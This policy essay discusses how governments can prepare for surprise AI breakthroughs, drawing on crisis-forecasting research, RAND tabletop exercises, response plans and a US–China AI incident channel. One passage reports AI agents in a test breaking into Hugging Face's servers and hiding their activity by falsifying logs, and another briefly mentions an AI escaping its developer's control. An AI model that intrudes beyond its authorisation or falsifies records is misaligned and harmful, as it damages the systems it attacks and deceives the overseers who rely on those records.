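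The main obstacles to predicting crises with AI are too little data and the difficulty of modelling individuals. Crises are rare, so most datasets hold only dozens or hundreds of examples, while the researchers would like tens of thousands. No database could have identified the Tunisian fruit seller whose suicide set off the Arab Spring. The researchers think AI could be more useful for tracking known risk indicators and for quickly working out possible consequences after a shock.

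They propose a programme for Britain and the United States in three phases, with these rough costs:

| Phase | Staff | Start-up cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect, label and share data | 40–300 | Under $10 million | $10–60 million |
| 2. Build many specialised models to assist analysts | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
| 3. Combine them in one large simulation of conflict | 400–600 | $520 million–$1.06 billion | $80–120 million |

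Balakrishnan and colleagues took their cost figures from a 2019 estimate of staff and buildings for new military space organisations, so the figures leave out most of the computing costs. They warn that even a model costing $10 billion to train might not be good enough for the third phase. The first phase looks like the best value, because analysts could use well-organised data even if the simulation never worked.

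The evidence of success so far is thin. The researchers cite press reports that commercial software predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and that a military system predicted Taliban attacks, but they do not give the number of false alarms, without which nobody can judge a warning system. They suggest testing models on Pearl Harbor or September 11 with only the information analysts had then. But a language model trained on history books could pass such a test by reproducing what it learned about the attacks instead of predicting them. The study also deals mainly with wars and unrest. It is less reliable on Chinese AI, since it describes Moonshot, a separate company, as a model made by Alibaba.

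Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, is more pessimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (International Security, 2026), he argues that AI will improve short-term political forecasts but will not eliminate strategic surprise, because the data are often missing, secret or false. His *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) gives an example from 1962, when American U-2s did not fly over Cuba for 38 days. CIA analysts had no photographs, and since the Soviets had never put offensive missiles in a place like Cuba, they concluded that there were none there. A system trained on past behaviour would tend to make the same mistake.

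Deception makes the problem worse, since AI can produce false documents and images in bulk. Brenner adds that people, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts about them. He also doubts that any machine could have changed the mind of Israel's intelligence chief in 1973.

The two sides agree that the data are poor but disagree about whether money can fix them. Brenner is probably right about a leader's secret intentions, because a larger archive of past wars would not have contained Sadat's change of plan. His objection about closed minds is also sound, but it applies equally to warnings from human analysts. Balakrishnan and colleagues recognise a similar danger, that leaders who receive a warning earlier may put off acting on it.

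His argument has less force against modest uses of AI. Models have improved a great deal since the April 2025 study, and much of the evidence about Chinese AI is public, plentiful and technical. Software that read every new Chinese paper and flagged surprising claims could have alerted an analyst to V3's training cost a month before investors reacted to it. Because the weights were also public, the analyst could then have asked engineers to test the model instead of relying on the company's claims about its performance.

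## How should governments prepare for a breakthrough they do not foresee?

Roberta Wohlstetter concluded from Pearl Harbor that governments cannot count on clear warning, so their defences must work without it and they should decide beforehand how to respond to ambiguous signs. Writing in the early 1960s with nuclear war in mind, she added that a country must be able to respond to repeated false alarms without starting a war. The US Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, which her husband Albert helped to devise at RAND, let bombers take off on a doubtful alarm but had them turn back at a set point unless they received a further order to attack, so a false alarm wasted little more than fuel.

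### Defences that work against anyone

The equivalent for AI is measures that help no matter who makes the breakthrough. An attacker with a very strong model still has to enter a computer network, move through it and do damage. Hospitals and power companies can make each step harder by repairing known flaws quickly, dividing their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, keeping copies of data offline and practising work without computers. These precautions help against a foreign intelligence service, a criminal with a downloaded model or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. Backups and practice matter most against an unforeseen model, which may exploit flaws that no defender knows about. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends more AI expertise inside government and the careful use of AI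 in cyber defence.

One way to protect model weights from theft is to limit how fast data can leave the building that holds them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer caps all outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the same theft takes about 93 days, which gives staff time to notice it. The cap is harder to apply where a model serves millions of customers, and it does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk. Protecting American weights also does not stop a rival from building its own model.

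### The case for assuming the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that optimists and sceptics alike should be ready for AI events that could force a change of strategy this decade. They draw on the experience of recent presidents. The attacks of September 11 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab uprisings drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. In each case, officials could see many of the underlying trends but had to improvise because they had not planned for the hardest form those trends might take. Chorev and Predd do not claim to know how AI will develop, but they expect it to be even more disruptive.

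Despite the title, this is an argument for planning for the worst case, not a prediction that it will happen. Its main strength is that it does not depend on any particular forecast. But all three examples are events that did happen. Officials who had prepared in 2000 for the hardest form of every trend they could see would have had a very long list, and most of the events on it would never have happened. Chorev and Predd write that some ideas that now seem infeasible or unnecessary will look self-evident in hindsight. Others will look wasteful, and officials cannot tell in advance which are which, so the principle needs a limit on cost.

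### What crisis exercises have found

RAND has tried to find out what officials would need by putting them through simulated crises. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the president's senior security advisers, discuss options that their staff present and recommend what the president should do. Girven, who works on the series, says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to a rival's breakthrough. RAND ran it six times. Participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. A leading American company then said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support.

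Both messages contained technical claims, so before deciding anything else the participants had to judge whether 12 months was realistic and whether the company had done what it said. They also disagreed about what China would gain by getting there first. Those who thought the first country would have a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response, even though it would bypass the government's normal procedures and might make a crisis with China less stable. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

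Neither the participants nor real officials could settle that disagreement during a crisis meeting. The participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly how long a first mover's advantage would last. Analysts could do much of this work in advance, for instance by estimating what a six-month lead would be worth in cyber operations, submarine detection or weapons design. A president who already had those estimates would depend less on advisers' instincts.

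Other exercises point to similar needs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND asked a simulated Principals Committee, the president's cabinet-level security group, for a recommendation. Its four runs showed the need for rapid AI and cyber analysis, resilient infrastructure and a response plan prepared before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. It also identifies a need for early warning and prepared playbooks.

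Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In these exercises, the governments knew only what the AI developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and government contracts to get more information from developers.

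Exercises like these are good evidence of what officials do not know and would have to ask, but much weaker evidence that any recommended policy would work, because no real rival responds to it. The designers also decide which events are plausible, and officials who have rehearsed a race to AGI several times may start to expect one. Still, officials needed technical judgement of their own in scenarios as different as a Chinese crash programme and a cyber crisis, so that finding probably does not depend on the details of any one scenario.

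### Teams, plans and public statements

Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend assembling a trusted team of experts before a surprise, because chances to benefit from the new technology or limit the damage may pass quickly. They also want governments to write response plans for particular fields and rehearse them. A plan may not fit the event, but people who have worked on it know what resources they have, who can make which decisions, and where the bureaucracy is likely to cause delays.

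They also propose a devil's advocate for policy. Israel's unit challenges intelligence estimates, whereas this official would press leaders to prepare for events that analysts consider unlikely. Betts's objection that leaders discount an appointed dissenter applies less here, because the official only has to make sure that somebody has written a plan for a Chinese breakthrough, not change anyone's mind about its probability. The plan could still go unused, as reforms often do, so regular rehearsal matters.

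Their last piece of advice is that governments should decide in advance who will speak to the public and through which channels, because frightened people will not know whom to trust. Several Nordic governments have already sent citizens handbooks on what to do in a crisis. For AI, governments should also decide what evidence officials can publish. Eisenhower's best evidence after Sputnik was secret, and the White House had no test results to offer when investors panicked over DeepSeek-R1. If an official could have promised results by a certain date, people would have had a reason to wait.

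### If a rival releases a model that matches the best

A government should first check how well the model performs tasks that could do serious harm, especially cyber operations. The developer's own results are a poor guide, as DeepSeek V4 showed. Based on how long recent tests took, the government can expect a rough answer about cyber skills within a week and a broader assessment within a month. It should also try to learn whether the developer mostly copied American models or found new methods. New methods would be more worrying, and American engineers should try to reproduce them.

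Some steps make sense before the results arrive. Agencies can keep the model off government computers and ask network operators to speed up repairs. If the weights are public, defenders can use the model to search for flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The government can relax these measures if the model turns out to be ordinary.

The government should wait for the assessment before it imposes new export controls, grants large subsidies or shortens safety tests on American models. Investors' panic over R1 soon faded, but a law passed during it would probably still be in force. Waiting a month does little harm in this case, because the rival has caught up but is not yet ahead.

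The exception is a dangerous ability that American companies have deliberately withheld. If an open model can write complete exploits, attackers can use it on the day its weights are released, and nobody can recall the copies. Infrastructure operators should get a warning after the first rough test, even if later tests might show less danger.

### If a rival claims a breakthrough that nobody can check

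A public boast or an informant's report may describe a model that no outsider can test. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that early reports of real scientific breakthroughs are hard to tell from errors, and many claims the media call revolutionary turn out to be hype. Their example is cold fusion, which would have transformed energy production if other scientists had been able to reproduce it.

Officials should first distinguish a rival's intentions from its achievements. The imaginary Chinese programme in the RAND exercise was a decision to spend money, which gives strategic warning but doesn't prove a result. Carrying out such a plan would leave traces. If half of the $200 billion went into data centres at, say, $50 billion per gigawatt, they would draw about 2 gigawatts, ten times the power needed for a training run like Grok 4's. Satellite images that showed no such construction would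 be good evidence against that version of the plan, but much weaker evidence against a small team with an efficient method.

If the claim is public, other governments can challenge the rival to demonstrate the model without revealing how it works. They could choose problems that are very hard to solve but easy to check, such as open mathematical questions whose proofs a computer can check. A demonstration on problems the rival picked would be weaker evidence, since it might have spent years preparing the answers. A refusal shows little, because the rival would have reasons to refuse whether it had a real secret or was bluffing.

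Meanwhile the government can collect more intelligence on the claim, ask several American laboratories whether the described method is feasible, and check important networks for intruders. It should not repeat the claim as fact, start a crash programme or move military forces, since the claim may be a bluff like Khrushchev's. But it should set a date to review any decision it postpones, because otherwise waiting for evidence becomes the procrastination that Schelling listed among the causes of surprise.

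An American company's claim is easier to check because the government can ask to send its own testers. The company in the exercise wanted public support, so it had as much reason to exaggerate as a foreign government would.

### If intrusions suggest an unknown, stronger model

Defenders don't have time to find out who is responsible for an attack already under way before they respond. They should isolate the affected machines, change passwords, repair the flaws they can find and save the logs, whoever the attacker is. Most of these steps are easy to reverse, but disconnecting a hospital's systems can harm patients, so staff need to practise working without them.

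The attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, shows why governments should not guess who is behind an attack. In July 2026 an intruder broke into its servers by combining stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Berlinski writes in *The Thought* that the attack was so sophisticated that many experts suspected a foreign government. But OpenAI's models had carried it out during a test, and OpenAI and Hugging Face needed days to trace it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

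If American officials had blamed China in the first few days, they would have accused it of an attack by an American company's software, and Beijing might have had trouble proving its innocence. Officials should therefore call the major domestic developers first and ask each to check whether any of its systems were running tests at the time. Shamir and colleagues' exercises suggest that this works only if the companies have to answer, so governments should create the duty to report before a crisis.

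Engineers can then build a copy of the network and test whether existing models can repeat the intrusion. If the models succeed, an unknown model isn't needed to explain the attack. If they fail, a stronger model becomes more likely, but skilled human hackers or many ordinary agents working together could also be responsible. Governments should hold off on public accusations, sanctions and retaliation until investigators have ruled out an accident and these other explanations. Retaliation is especially hard to reverse because the other side may respond.

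### The danger of overreacting

Preparing for the worst can do harm. A government may waste money on threats that never appear, frighten the public or convince a rival that it is preparing to attack. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will prompt everyone to deploy unsafe AI systems, not that the country will fall behind. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) compares a race to superintelligence with the nuclear arms race, which brought the United States closer to destruction than at any other time in its history.

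The RAND exercises give this objection some support. The participants who most feared a Chinese first-mover advantage were also the most willing to bypass the procedures that slow a government down. If Chinese officials hold similar exercises and reason the same way, each government's preparations could confirm the other's fears. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

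For the first response to a surprise, governments can meet most of this objection by favouring measures that are cheap and purely defensive. Offline backups at a hospital cost little, do not threaten China and protect against ordinary criminals even if no breakthrough comes. A standing team of testers costs far less than a crash programme and can help to prevent one by telling ministers when a frightening model is ordinary.

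The reply works less well for measures that are harder to classify as defensive. An agency that uses AI to find flaws in its own software could exploit the same flaws in software used abroad. A Chinese analyst who sees the agency hiring specialists and buying chips cannot tell whether it plans to fix the flaws or exploit them. Better defences can also make a country more willing to attack, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Stricter secrecy around American models protects them from theft but makes it harder for Beijing to judge how far ahead they are, which may lead it to assume the worst.

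Security measures can also conflict with one another. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that restricting the best models to governments and trusted parties reduces some dangers but further concentrates power. Such limits can also leave defenders worse off, since a small water company without access cannot use the best model to check its own systems.

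Finally, cheap defences may not be enough. Repairing networks would not help a navy whose submarines had suddenly become detectable. The government would need new submarines or a countermeasure, either of which would take years and a great deal of money. It could reduce the risk by keeping several lines of research open in peacetime, as ARPA did after Sputnik. But if a breakthrough gave one country a decisive and lasting advantage, the government would still face the choice between an expensive race and an agreement with the rival.

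### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Direct communication could prevent some misunderstandings. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, quotes both governments' statements, which are almost the same except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI".

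The announcement left out the details that would make a channel useful. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted at the time that the channel had no starting date and that nobody had specified which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should be told quickly about anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

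On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the US and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. It is unclear whether the incident channel has begun to operate.

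The channel would help most with unexplained intrusions. If American software accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could tell Beijing it was an accident before Beijing retaliated. A denial would be less helpful, since a guilty government would also deny responsibility. The agreement also does not require either government to reveal a breakthrough, and a government that had secretly made a valuable discovery would have no reason to disclose it.

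Political tension could also close the channel when it is most needed. The American and Chinese militaries have held talks on safety at sea under an agreement signed in 1998. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that these talks stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024.
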